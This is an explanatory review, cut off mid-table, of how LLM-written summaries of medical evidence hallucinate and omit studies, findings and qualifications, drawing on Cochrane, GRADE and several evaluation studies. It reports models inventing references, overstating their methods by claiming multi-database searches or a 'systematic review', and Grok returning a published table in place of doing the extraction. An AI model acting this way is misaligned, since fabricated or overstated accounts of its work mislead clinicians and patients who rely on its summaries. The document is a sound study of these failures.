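# Hallucination and omission in AI-generated summaries of health evidence

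## How health evidence is summarised, and what hallucination and omission mean

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting what comes next. Clinicians and policymakers now read LLM-drafted summaries of medical research, which go wrong in two main ways. A hallucination is content that is false or that the source material does not support, such as a reference to a trial that never took place. An omission is the absence of a study, finding or qualification that a reader would need to make a good decision. Neither error makes the prose read any worse. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, note that medical hallucinations can be harder to spot than everyday ones because they use the right clinical terms and seem logically coherent.

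What an error costs depends on where it enters the chain from research to treatment. In health care that chain is unusually formal.

### From trial to decision

Evidence about a treatment often starts with a randomised trial, in which researchers assign patients to a treatment or a comparison by chance and then record what happens in each group. RECOVERY, a British trial of covid-19 treatments, assigned 2,104 hospital patients to the steroid dexamethasone and 4,321 to usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9% of the dexamethasone group had died, compared with 25.7% of the usual care group (Horby, Lim and colleagues, 2021). The benefit depended heavily on how ill patients were. Among those on a mechanical ventilator, 29.3% died with dexamethasone and 41.4% without it. Among those on oxygen but not a ventilator, 23.3% died with the drug and 26.2% without it. Patients who needed no breathing support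 died slightly more often with the drug (17.8%, compared with 14.0%), though chance could explain that difference.

One trial rarely settles a question, so researchers conduct systematic reviews, in which they search for all the research on a question by a stated method, appraise it and combine the results. Combining the numbers statistically is called meta-analysis. Researchers often treat reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation, as the reference standard.

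Reviewers then rate how far a reader can trust each estimate. Most use GRADE, a scale with four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, list five grounds for marking evidence down:

- risk of bias, the chance that a study's design or conduct has distorted its result
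- inconsistency between studies
- indirectness, where the studies looked at somewhat different patients or outcomes
- imprecision
- publication bias, where unwelcome results stay in the drawer

Review authors normally stop there. According to the *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013), a guideline panel is responsible for weighing benefits against harms, costs and patients' preferences and issuing a recommendation. The panel judges the strength of that recommendation separately from the certainty of the evidence. In the handbook's example, high-quality evidence shows that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for lung cancer extends life by a few months on average, but the treatment is hard on patients, so a panel may recommend it only weakly.

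The whole sequence took less than three months for steroids in covid-19. RECOVERY's preliminary results appeared in June 2020. In July, a World Health Organization (WHO) panel of 23 people, including two covid-19 survivors, reviewed eight trials with 7,184 patients, and the guideline came out on 4 September. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (Lamontagne, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2020) reports that steroids probably prevent 87 deaths per 1,000 critically ill patients and 67 per 1,000 severely ill ones (moderate certainty). In milder cases, they may cause 39 extra deaths per 1,000, with a range from 12 fewer to 107 more (low certainty). The panel made a strong recommendation for steroids in severe and critical illness and a weak one against them in milder cases.

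A doctor on a ward, or an official deciding how much of the drug to buy, may see only that last line or a paraphrase of it. Each step shortens the text from the one before, and an LLM can now do the shortening at any step.

### What a summary has to keep

Cochrane already specifies what a summary must not omit. Its reviews should include a "summary of findings" table, which names the population, the intervention, the comparison and up to seven outcomes, including harms. For each outcome, the table gives the size of the effect, the number of participants and studies, and the certainty rating.

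The covid-19 case shows why a summary needs to state the population precisely. "Dexamethasone reduces deaths in hospital patients with covid-19" accurately reports RECOVERY's overall result, but it gives the wrong direction of effect for patients who are not short of oxygen.

Dose is part of the intervention. In RECOVERY, low doses of steroids reduced deaths in COVID-19 patients who were low on oxygen. The investigators later tested higher doses, and *Higher dose corticosteroids in hospitalised COVID-19 patients requiring ventilatory support (RECOVERY)* cites their finding that these harmed patients who were low on oxygen but not on ventilatory support. Usual care had also changed between the two trials. In 2020 it mostly meant no steroid (8% of that group received one), but by the time of the higher-dose trial it included 6 mg of dexamethasone a day. A summary that says both trials compared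 "steroids" with "usual care" describes two quite different experiments in the same words.

Schünemann and colleagues illustrate the remaining elements with a review of compression stockings on long flights. The stockings cut the risk of symptomless deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, by 90%. Researchers had to look for these clots. None of the 2,821 participants developed a clot with symptoms, so the trials could not estimate the effect on clots a traveller would notice. The 90% figure also has to be read alongside the baseline risk. For low-risk passengers, it means a drop from 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

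A single word can show how certain the evidence is. In another of their examples, probiotics "probably" reduce diarrhoea in children under five who take antibiotics (moderate certainty) and "may" reduce it in older children (low certainty). An editor trimming for length could easily cut both words and lose that distinction. Harms are also easy to omit because the evidence on them is often limited. Only 11 of the 16 probiotic trials reported on side effects.

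### Where the text comes from

An LLM can produce a summary in three ways, and the errors to expect differ with each.

A model can write a summary from its weights alone, the numbers set during training. People loosely call this writing from memory. The model has no source document to draw on, and the reader has none to check the summary against. *Appraising the Potential Uses and Harms of Large Language Models* (Yun, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Galactica, which Meta released in 2022 as a model that could "store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge". Asked for an article on the benefits of eating crushed glass, it produced a confident account of a study in which glass lowered stomach acid. *The Clinicians' Guide to Large Language Models* (Roustan and Bastardot, 2025) explains that a model picks a probable continuation of the text so far, and that factual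 accuracy is at best a by-product. Writing from weights therefore allows every type of error: invented references and figures, obsolete advice, and the omission of any study published after training ended.

A user can also give the model the documents, say twenty trial abstracts, and ask for a synthesis. The model then has a source, but it can still contradict that source, add material from its training or drop findings. Whether the summary covers all the relevant studies depends mostly on whoever chose the documents. Yun and colleagues point out that supplying every relevant trial assumes somebody has already done the search and screening, which is a large part of the work of a review.

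In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a database or the web and passes the results to the model. This helps when the model's knowledge is out of date, and it should make fabricated references rarer, since the references come from search results. But the model never receives studies that the search misses, and a real reference can still be cited for a claim it does not support. Roustan and Bastardot warn that search tools do not guarantee an answer free of hallucinations. Kim and colleagues found that search lowered hallucination rates in models from early 2025, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but did not eliminate hallucinations. Retrieval helped less where a model failed to reconcile the retrieved text with what it had learned in training.

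### Types of error

To compare the types, suppose a review of a migraine tablet covers five trials in 2,000 adults aged 18 to 65. Compared with placebo, the tablet prevented two migraine days a month (moderate certainty). The largest trial found no benefit. Liver damage occurred in 4% of people on the tablet and 1% of those on placebo.

| Error | Sentence in the summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
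| Fabricated reference | "Hartley et al. (2021) confirmed the benefit in 900 patients." | The paper does not exist. |
| Contradiction of the source | "The tablet prevented four migraine days a month." | The review found two. |
| Unsupported claim | "The tablet also improved sleep," with the review as its reference. | The review exists but did not look at sleep. |
| Lost study | "Trials have found that the tablet prevents migraine." | The largest trial, which found no benefit, is missing. |
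| Lost finding | "The tablet prevented two migraine days a month." | The liver damage is missing. |
| Lost qualification | "The tablet prevents migraine in adults." | The age limit and the moderate certainty are missing. |

The top three are hallucinations and the bottom three omissions. A lost qualification often produces an overgeneralisation, a conclusion broader than the study warrants.

An unsupported claim may still be true. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the field, separates output that contradicts the source from output that adds to it, and notes that the additions are often accurate. They are still a problem in a health summary, because a reader who checks the reference won't find them there. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026), a paper on clinical notes, describes newer models as less prone to outright fabrication and more prone to plausible statements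 that nobody can verify.

### Why an omission leaves no mark

A suspicious reader can look up a specific detail in each hallucination in the table: an author's name, the number four, or the word "sleep". The sentence with the omission is accurate, but nothing in it would lead a reader to look for the missing finding about the liver.

*Understanding LLM Behavior in Multi-Target Cross-Lingual Summarization* (2026) puts this difference into set notation. Let S be the factual items in the source (names, numbers and the like), R those in a reference summary that serves as the model answer, and G those in the generated summary. Then:

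- hallucinated items = G \ (S ∪ R), everything in the generated text that appears in neither the source nor the reference
- omitted items = R \ G, everything in the reference that the generated text lacks

A check for hallucinations starts from G, which the reader has, while a check for omissions starts from R, which the reader of a summary does not have. Even with the source, somebody has to decide what the summary should have kept, because any summary is meant to leave out most of S. Two competent reviewers could draw up different lists.

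Cochrane's tables avoid this problem because their authors fix the important outcomes in advance and give each one a row, whether or not any data exist. The stockings table has a row for deaths, which records that none occurred. A missing outcome would leave a visible gap in the table, which it would not do in a paragraph.

### Why error rates do not compare

Published error rates for LLMs vary widely, partly because researchers count different things under the same name. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a benchmark's definition of hallucination affects what it measures. *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from factual error, so an answer that fits the model's training data is not a hallucination even if it is now out of date, though it can still mislead a clinician. Kim and colleagues use a broader definition that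 includes any misleading medical content. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) lists omission as one type of hallucination, so a hallucination rate based on its definition would include omissions.

The unit matters at least as much. Some studies count errors per reference, some per sentence, some per summary and some per published paper. For example, 100 summaries with 40 sentences and 10 references each contain 4,000 sentences and 1,000 references. If 40 sentences are wrong, five of them because each cites a different fabricated reference, then 1% of sentences are wrong and 0.5% of references are fabricated. The share of summaries with an error could be anywhere from 1% to 40%, depending on whether the wrong sentences are all in one summary or spread across 40.

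Other studies use units less closely related to summaries. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) examined the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering, and reported 7.7% hallucination and 1.7% omission for GPT-4o. Another LLM judged the reasoning. Human experts confirmed about 98% of the omissions it flagged, but that figure doesn't measure how many omissions it missed.

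Converting a sentence rate into a document rate takes one assumption and a line of arithmetic. If 1% of sentences are wrong, each sentence has a 0.99 chance of being right. If errors are also independent, so that one wrong sentence makes the next no more or less likely to be wrong, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 40 times, or about 0.67. The chance of at least one error is the remainder:

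1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33

So an error rate that sounds negligible per sentence leaves a third of summaries with at least one error. The chance of an error rises with length. At the same rate of 1% per sentence, a 10-sentence abstract has about a 10% chance of containing at least one error, and a 100-sentence report has about a 63% chance.

Errors are probably not independent, though. An LLM bases each sentence on the ones before it, so a wrong figure near the start can carry through to the conclusion, and summaries of topics that the training data covered badly will tend to contain several errors. If errors cluster like this, the same number of errors will be spread over fewer summaries. With ten errors in each affected summary, the 40 wrong sentences above would be in four of the 100 summaries.

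Errors clustered in one summary are much easier to catch with a spot check, though they are worse for whoever gets that summary. A reader who checks 10 random sentences out of 40 has a 25% chance of finding the error if there is only one, and about a 96% chance of finding at least one if there are ten.

Omission rates can't be calculated per sentence, because a missing finding has no sentence to count. Researchers instead compare the summary with a list of what it should have included, so the rate depends on the length of the list. One missing harm is 14% of a seven-outcome table but 2% of a 50-item checklist.

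## What review experts found in generated evidence summaries

In spring 2023, Yun and colleagues showed LLM-written summaries to professional systematic reviewers and recorded their opinions. They did not aim to measure an error rate. Their paper opens with the example of Galactica, a Meta model that generated a fictitious study of eating crushed glass.

### Galactica

Meta put Galactica online as a public demo on 15 November 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained it on 48 million scientific papers, plus textbooks, encyclopedias and other reference material, and suggested in *Galactica* that it could write literature reviews automatically. The model generated text from its weights alone, without retrieving documents. They acknowledged that a model that stores knowledge this way may blend pieces of information together, and they saw a strong case for adding retrieval later.

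They also tagged every citation in the training text, so the model learned to predict a reference from the words around it. A predicted reference can fit the sentence without matching any paper. Yun and colleagues later found invented references in their own test outputs, including a 12-week study of a bladder drug in Japanese patients.

The journalist Tristan Greene (2022) got Galactica to recommend crushed glass for weight loss, as a source of "dietary silicon". Greene pointed out that a reader who looked up dietary silicon would find real research on it.

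Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Greene that academics and journalists have a duty to avoid getting fooled. Meta took the demo down on 17 November, after three days. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that Galactica was a research project and was never meant for writing papers. She also said it hallucinated less than other models because it was trained on scientific text. But the model's documentation on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, includes a warning that good academic training text does not prevent hallucination, especially on less-cited subjects.

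Hardly anyone would believe the answer about crushed glass. Yun and colleagues wanted to know what happens with questions that reviewers actually ask, and whether experts are as hard to fool as LeCun assumed.

### Sixteen experts and 128 summaries

In February 2023 the team took the newest review title from each of Cochrane's 37 medical topics and removed duplicates, which left 32 titles. They gave each title to three models: ChatGPT, BioMedLM (2.7 billion parameters, trained on biomedical papers) and a mid-sized version of Galactica (6.7 billion parameters, compared with 120 billion in the largest). Galactica received each title in two formats, so there were four summaries per title and 128 in all.

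The prompts were very simple. ChatGPT's was "Give me a review on", followed by the title. The team gave the models no studies to summarise. It chose reviews that Cochrane had published or updated after the models' training ended, to reduce the chance that the reviews were in the training data.

The researchers then emailed 40 experts and interviewed 16 of them for about an hour each. Nine were in the US, three in the UK, two in Australia, and one each in China and Greece. Half had contributed to more than 100 reviews. Only one had used an LLM for review work. Each expert saw at most three summaries: two drawn at random from six the team had picked by hand, and one on the subject of a review the expert had recently worked on.

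All 16 review experts found at least some of the summaries essentially indistinguishable from real reviews at first glance. They knew a model had written them, so this was an impression and not a blind test. All 16 also agreed that LLMs were not ready to produce medical reviews directly, mainly because the results were hard to verify.

### Two of the summaries beside the real reviews

One of the six samples was ChatGPT's summary on stem cell treatment for brain injury in premature babies, which reported 16 randomised trials with 1,153 infants. It described no significant effect on the injuries themselves but a 42% lower risk of cerebral palsy or developmental delay, and it concluded that the treatment was safe. Cochrane's *Stem cell-based therapies for brain injury in newborns born preterm*, which covers the evidence up to April 2022, includes no trials. The reviewers found nine studies and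 excluded them all because of their design. Three trials were still under way, the smallest with 20 babies.

ChatGPT had appraised its trials and noted, in one sentence, a high risk of bias in most of them. But a research methodologist among the 16 worried that many people would go straight to the conclusion and think the treatment was fine, when "we really have no clue where those studies came from".

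A second sample, on myo-inositol, would be harder to catch. Myo-inositol is a naturally occurring sugar that pregnant women can take as a supplement to prevent gestational diabetes. ChatGPT described a 2021 review of eight trials with 1,511 women, in which the supplement cut the risk by 31%. Cochrane's *Taking myo-inositol as a dietary supplement during pregnancy* covers seven trials with 1,319 women and reports a 47% reduction. Both texts conclude that the supplement "may" help and that more research is needed.

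The worst flaw in ChatGPT's summary is that it omits three points from the Cochrane review. Cochrane rated the certainty of the evidence as low to very low, cautioned that six of the seven trials took place in Italy, and found that the supplement may prevent high blood pressure disorders in pregnancy, with a larger estimated effect than for diabetes. ChatGPT's caveat that further studies are needed would apply to almost any review.

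### What the experts objected to

Nearly all participants said some summaries lacked key information. Some were little more than an introduction, and others covered only one or a few studies. An epidemiologist pointed out that one summary gave numerical results without assessing risk of bias.

Eight participants found the summaries too general. One Galactica abstract, on dental problems in people with the blood disorder thalassaemia, described patients as having a wide range of complications and needing a multidisciplinary approach. An epidemiologist thought its statements were probably correct but uninformative, a problem that a check for hallucinations would not catch.

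Tracing information to its source was a bigger problem. A guideline developer wanted to trace each figure to a particular trial and the paper that reported it, but couldn't do so from the summaries. Many references were difficult or impossible to find, often because the models had made them up. Participants also found strong conclusions that no evidence supported. A professor who read a summary on the topic of their own review said that it "found evidence that we did not find" and drew conclusions the review team had avoided for lack of evidence.

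Ten of the 16 experts feared that such summaries would mislead readers, because the formal scientific style makes a wrong conclusion look authoritative. Later experiments tested this on clinicians. Eleven worried about members of the public asking LLMs for medical evidence directly. A journal editor asked who would correct an error once it was found, since a journal normally goes back to the authors. Four thought that LLMs would copy the mediocre methods of the average published review and so produce more mediocre reviews.

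The team roughly tallied what the 128 outputs contained, counting 107 occurrences of contradiction, either within a summary or with the human-written abstract, and 27 of agreement. Neither figure is an error rate, since the categories are loose and can overlap. The team's example of agreement is a summary that matched the real review's count of 22 trials but reported 1,503 participants instead of 3,393.

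### Whether checking costs the time saved

The experts saw uses for LLMs. About half would use one for a first draft, and nine for the outline of a review, such as its headings. Several suggested plain-language summaries for the public. Two thought a generated summary might reveal bias in a human draft or point to a missing study. Others mentioned search strategies, data extraction and statistical code.

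In most of these uses, people still handle the evidence. A former journal editor said they would be happier with an LLM-written abstract if the review team had already done the analysis and the model could draw only on that. Writing such an abstract is a much narrower task than writing a review from a title.

The professor quoted above raised an objection that applies even here. Somebody has to verify every number, and if that takes too long, the gain in efficiency may not be worth it. Another participant guessed that checking might eventually become easier than doing the work oneself, but wasn't sure. The trade-off looks especially bad for a summary written from the model's weights, because a reviewer who wants to know whether it has missed a trial has to search for trials, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

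The study collected opinions from only 16 people, who saw a handful of hand-picked summaries. Two of the three models were small even for 2023, all three generated text without looking up sources, and better prompts might have led to different problems. Yun and colleagues say the findings may not apply to later systems. The complaints are still a useful list of problems to check for in those systems, particularly ones that search the literature before generating a summary.

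### Background questions in US government reviews

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) runs a programme of systematic reviews that inform clinical guidelines and health policy. Alongside their main questions about treatments, some of these reviews answer "contextual questions" about background, such as what happens to patients with untreated spinal cord compression in the neck. There is no standard method for answering contextual questions, so it is tempting to use an LLM.

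In *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, Hempel, Sysawang and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot one contextual question from each of 25 reviews, five of them still unpublished. Two raters who knew these reviews well compared the chatbot's answers with the human-written ones. Despite the 2026 publication date, the models are from the same period as those in the 2023 interviews: ChatGPT version 3, Bard, Claude 2 and Perplexity. Perplexity could supply references, but the other three could not, even when asked.

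The raters gave the answers an average of 4.48 out of 5 for structure but only 2.86 for agreement with the human-written answers. After discussing their differences, they settled on only five outright mistakes in the 25 reviews: one contradiction, one factual error (about glaucoma and eyesight) and three untraceable references. All three references were in a single answer about migraine. The named authors had published on the subject, but a research librarian could not find the papers.

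That result is much better than the 2023 interviews would suggest, but the answers' vagueness probably helped. The raters repeatedly described them as general background that did not quite address the question, which is hard to get wrong. The result also depends heavily on how an error is defined. An answer on oral health in children was ultimately counted as having no errors, although one rater noted that it simply assumed the interventions worked, which "could be considered an error". The other rater called it much more comprehensive and useful than the published answer.

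The checking was also less independent than it could have been. The raters used the published review as their main standard. Where it did not cover a point, they consulted other sources, including PubMed, Google and Copilot, which is itself an LLM tool.

Two of the 2023 complaints clearly also apply here. The answers sounded confident and rarely acknowledged uncertainty, and most came with no sources. Evaluating one answer took between 10 minutes and an hour. Hempel and colleagues did not record how long a person needs to write such an answer from scratch, so their study can't show whether the chatbot saved time.

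### Ten headache specialists

A better test of newer systems came out in June 2026. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system and ran it with Anthropic's Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1. The researchers generated the summaries in early 2025, so these models too are well behind current ones.

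The system worked in five steps:

1. An LLM turned the clinical question into a search of PubMed, the main database of medical papers.
2. The software fetched the matching abstracts.
3. An LLM decided which were relevant.
4. It summarised each relevant abstract.
5. It combined these into one short summary with references.

A headache specialist refined the prompts using three practice questions. The prompts contained instructions to favour stronger types of study, cite original research and give details such as drug doses. Yun and colleagues gave their models far less help.

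Ten specialists from the US and Canada, with an average of 21.9 years' experience, then each wrote a 200–300-word summary on one question, without using an LLM. Each also assessed the summaries for five other questions, without knowing who or what had written them. Each question had four summaries, one by a specialist and three by the models, so there were 200 assessments. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, a summary started with 10 points and lost one for each flaw. Usefulness was a general rating out of 10.

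| Average score | Specialist | Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 9.14 | 9.12 | 8.16 | 8.56 |
| Completeness | 8.86 | 8.40 | 8.26 | 7.86 |
| Conciseness | 9.52 | 9.52 | 8.76 | 8.48 |
| Usefulness | 8.14 | 7.34 | 6.60 | 6.12 |

Lozano and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between Sonnet and the specialists on any of the four scores, but this doesn't show that they performed equally well. Sonnet scored 0.8 points lower on usefulness, and a gap that large would occur by chance only about 6% of the time if there were no real difference. The test also treated the two sets of 50 scores as unrelated, although the same people had scored both summaries of each question. A paired test would usually be more likely to detect a difference. When the specialists chose their favourite of the four summaries, they picked the human-written one 26 times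 out of 50.

### Which complaints survived retrieval

The generated summaries again resembled human writing, this time in a blinded test. The specialists correctly identified which of the four summaries a person had written 32 times out of 50, compared with about 12 or 13 expected from guessing. Half of the 18 wrong answers picked Sonnet's summary. Some of the best clues were mistakes in the human-written summaries, such as a recommendation for "inhalation of 100%" that left out the word "oxygen".

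Fabricated references had mostly disappeared. Sonnet lost no points for them, and they were uncommon in the other summaries. Misinterpretation of the literature was now the larger problem. Sonnet lost an average of 0.88 points for correctness, of which 0.30 was for fabricated content. The remaining 0.58 or so was for misinterpretation, compared with 0.18 for the specialists. Checking only that the cited papers exist would not catch these misinterpretations.

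By the same subtraction, the specialists lost about 0.68 points for fabricated content and references combined, more than twice as much as Sonnet. It seems unlikely that experienced doctors were inventing studies, but reviewers noticed that some human-written passages gave expert opinion without a reference, which a reader who doesn't know the author may not be able to distinguish from fabrication.

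The generated summaries still omitted material, and specialists lost the fewest points for missing concepts and key references. One reviewer who correctly identified the human-written summary noted that the others left out several contraindications, the circumstances in which a patient should not take a drug. Some of these omissions may come from the system's design, since it read only abstracts and could not use anything reported only in the full paper. Reviewers valued summaries that drew on the body of the paper and ones that interpreted findings for a clinician instead of listing them.

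The complaints about provenance differed from the one made in 2023. The newer summaries cited their sources, but reviewers could not always use them. One reviewer could not assess three references because they were unavailable or not in English. Another thought the AI summaries quoted their sources accurately but repeated wrong information from poor ones. The headache study did not measure this failure to weigh study quality, because its scoring had no item for risk of bias or certainty of evidence. Other researchers have tested for it directly.

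Some summaries also overstated the methods used to produce them. ChatGPT's 2023 stem cell review claimed a search of "multiple electronic databases." The 2025 system did run a search, but it used an LLM to sort abstracts from one database, which is not a systematic review. Some of its summaries still used that term, although nobody had asked for it.

The summaries also still take time to check. The organisers told each specialist to expect to spend about five hours on 20 summaries, or 15 minutes per summary. Together, the specialists spent more than 120 hours, or about 36 minutes per summary. That includes scoring and writing comments, which a doctor looking for an answer would skip. But the specialists were experts in the subject, and the texts they had written themselves for comparison were at most 300 words long.

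## Studies lost in search, screening and data extraction

The headache summaries could only be as complete as the abstracts their software fetched. Systematic reviews have the same weakness, because most of the work comes before the writing. Reviewers search databases for anything that might be relevant, which can return thousands of records. They screen the records by title and abstract, then by full text, and keep the few studies that fit the question. They extract data from each study, such as how many patients took part and how many were harmed, and rate its risk of bias. If a study or figure is lost during these steps, a summary can accurately report everything that remains and still be wrong about the treatment.

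### Two missing trials

Suppose ten trials compare a painkiller with placebo, each with 200 people on the drug and 200 on placebo. The drug relieves pain equally well in all ten. Eight of the trials are short, and two last a year. Serious bleeding occurs as follows:

| Trials | Bleeding on the drug | Bleeding on placebo | Extra cases per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight short trials | 16 of 1,600 | 16 of 1,600 | 0 |
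| Two year-long trials | 44 of 400 | 4 of 400 | 100 |
| All ten | 60 of 2,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 20 |

A review of all ten finds that the drug triples the risk of serious bleeding, from 1% to 3%. A review that loses the two long trials finds no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 fewer cases per 1,000 to 7 more. The full figure of 20 more is well outside that range. (These totals simply add up patients, whereas a proper meta-analysis would weight the trials.)

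The result for pain stays the same and the eight remaining trials agree with each other, so neither reveals that two trials are missing. A reviewer with all ten would notice that these two contradict the rest, look for the reason and perhaps lower the certainty rating for inconsistency.

### Search

A search would miss the two long trials if they were in a database it did not cover, or if their abstracts used another name for the drug. Omissions at this step are the hardest to fix because people who check the later steps see only the studies the search found.

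Early LLMs missed most of the relevant studies when they searched. Reviewers who searched five databases up to January 2025 found 19 peer-reviewed studies that compared generative AI with people on some part of a systematic review. They excluded preprints, conference abstracts and tests without a human comparison, and worked in pairs to select the studies and extract the data. In most of the 19 studies, the AI's results were compared with those of a published human review. In the three that tested searching, the AI tools found 4% to 32% of the relevant studies, with an average of 13%. In the one study that timed the work, AI took 5 to 57 minutes to design a search, compared with 644 minutes for people. The reviewers still recommended against using generative AI for searching.

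In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues tested six LLMs against their own group's published review of 18 studies of a radioactive treatment for advanced prostate cancer. They asked the models to find those studies in PubMed in February 2025 and again in April, using a basic prompt like one a team without special training might write.

| Model family | Found, February | Invented, February | Found, April | Invented, April |
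|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0 | 30 | 13 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 8 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Grok | not tested | not tested | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral Le Chat | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Claude, the sixth, had no access to PubMed and returned no list. In February, ChatGPT's first short lists contained only real papers, but it invented papers when the researchers asked for longer lists.

The number of invented papers fell from 43 to 1 in two months, but the best model still missed 5 of the 18 studies. The test covered one narrow topic, so the exact scores may not apply to other reviews.

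Newer chatbots do better, though results vary a lot between them. In July 2026, Liu, Jin and colleagues put the questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews to three chatbots with web search (*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*). The reviews came out after the models' training ended, and the prompts asked for original studies and ruled out reviews. On average, an answer from GPT-5.5 cited 63.1% of the studies in the corresponding Cochrane review, compared with 37.0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

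Those figures partly reflect the length of the answers. The reviews included an average of 22 studies each, and Gemini cited about four per answer, so it could rarely have found most of them. The prompts also did not ask for a complete list, and the researchers avoided the chatbots' slower "deep research" modes. But a doctor or patient with a quick question would probably use a chatbot in much the same way.

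Answers also cited more of the studies when the prompt came from a supposed evidence researcher (42.8%) than when it came from a supposed patient (36.1%). When Liu and colleagues repeated the same prompt, the answers did not reliably include the same studies.

Smaller studies were more likely to be lost. Of the 442 studies in the reviews, 114 appeared in none of the answers, and these had a median of 97 participants, compared with 195 for the studies that did appear. Each doubling of a study's size raised the odds that an answer cited it by 50%, after allowing for its age, how often other papers cited it and whether it was free to read. Losing small trials may change a pooled average little, because large trials carry more weight. A summary for a group studied only in small trials, such as children with a rare disease, would be affected much more.

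Search tools for researchers also miss studies. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested whether ChatGPT-5, Consensus, Elicit, Scite and PubMed would return the 59 studies in four human-written cardiology reviews. Twenty-six of the studies appeared in none of the results. Each query returned only about ten results, which limited PubMed as much as the AI tools.

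The choice of database can exclude relevant studies before a model reads anything. *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026) describes a team of LLM agents that redid a published analysis of treatments for advanced bowel cancer. The agents found 22 of the original 29 trials. The other seven were not in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. The agents also found 17 eligible studies that the original analysis did not include, so the human review was an imperfect standard for comparison.

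### Screening

During screening, a model might reject the two long painkiller trials because their abstracts describe them as safety studies and barely mention pain. The opposite mistake, keeping an irrelevant paper, mostly wastes reading time, because somebody can still reject it later.

Many published error rates combine relevant studies wrongly excluded with irrelevant ones wrongly included. In seven of the 19 early studies, AI tools screening titles and abstracts got 8% to 71% of decisions wrong, with a median of 34%. One study that tested screening of full papers found errors in 4% to 46% of decisions, depending on the type of document. These figures don't measure how many relevant studies a review would lose. If 20 of 1,000 records are relevant, a tool that rejects every record gets only 2% of decisions wrong but loses every relevant study.

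The more useful figure is recall, also called sensitivity, which is the share of relevant studies that the tool keeps. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews*, three older models screened titles and abstracts for five reviews. Qwen 2.5 had the lowest recall, at 77% in one review, while Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash kept at least 90% of the relevant studies in every review and sometimes all of them. But recall counts every study equally, so a review that keeps eight of the ten painkiller trials has a recall of 80%, whichever two it loses.

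Measured recall also depends on which human decision the model is compared with. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* reports that GPT-4o kept every study that ended up in a review of treatments for anhedonia, the loss of pleasure. Its recall fell as low as 58% in one batch when measured against the records that people had kept after reading titles and abstracts. People later rejected the records that GPT-4o had missed, so the review lost no studies.

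Human screeners also miss relevant studies. In *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate that one person screening abstracts alone wrongly excludes 13% of relevant studies. They suggest using AI as a second screener, which could catch some of these.

### Data extraction and risk of bias

A review can include both long trials and still omit the harm if the bleeding counts are in an appendix and the tool leaves that cell of the data table blank. The tool can also extract a wrong number, which can then enter the pooled estimate. In five of the 19 early studies, AI tools extracted 4% to 31% of items incorrectly. They did well with simple items such as publication year and number of participants, but worse with outcomes and descriptions of treatments, which a summary needs most.

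Sollini and colleagues gave the models all 18 papers and asked for 11 items from each. DeepSeek did best in April, with 93% of entries fully correct, but its errors were spread across many papers, so it got every item right for only seven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 92% in February to 82% in April, with no change of version. Grok found the published review online and returned its table, so the researchers could not score it.

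Human extraction is a weak standard too. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which researchers could not reproduce the extracted data for 17% of trials. In the paper's own system, two LLM agents fill in a 133-column table for each prostate cancer trial, and a third compares their answers. Without human help, the system scored 91.7% for accuracy, as marked by another LLM, Claude Opus 5. People then review the 15.6% of cells where the agents disagree or a second reading does not confirm the value. If they correct every error in those cells, accuracy rises to 95.2%.

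Most of the remaining errors are in cells that both agents left empty. Reviewing those as well would raise accuracy to 98.0%, but a person would then have to check 63.4% of the table. When both agents miss the same figure, their outputs match, so checking for disagreement is poorly suited to finding omissions.

Risk-of-bias ratings affect how much readers should trust the findings. If a tool wrongly rates the two long trials as unreliable, reviewers may leave them out of the main analysis, and the evidence of bleeding is lost again. If it is too lenient with poor trials, the summary may say that a drug "reduces" pain when the evidence supports only "may reduce". In three early studies, AI tools misjudged 10% to 15% of items for randomised trials and 40% to 56% for observational studies, in which researchers do not assign the treatment. Sollini and colleagues built a custom version of ChatGPT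 for this step. It agreed with the human ratings 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.29 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

### Systems that report beating human reviewers

Software that researchers design for reviewing has produced much better results than general chatbots with simple prompts. The best-known example is otto-SR, from Christian Cao of the University of Toronto and colleagues, who first posted their results in June 2025. It uses models such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, their preprint, compares it with graduate-level researchers on two tasks:

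| Task | Material | Answer key | otto-SR | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
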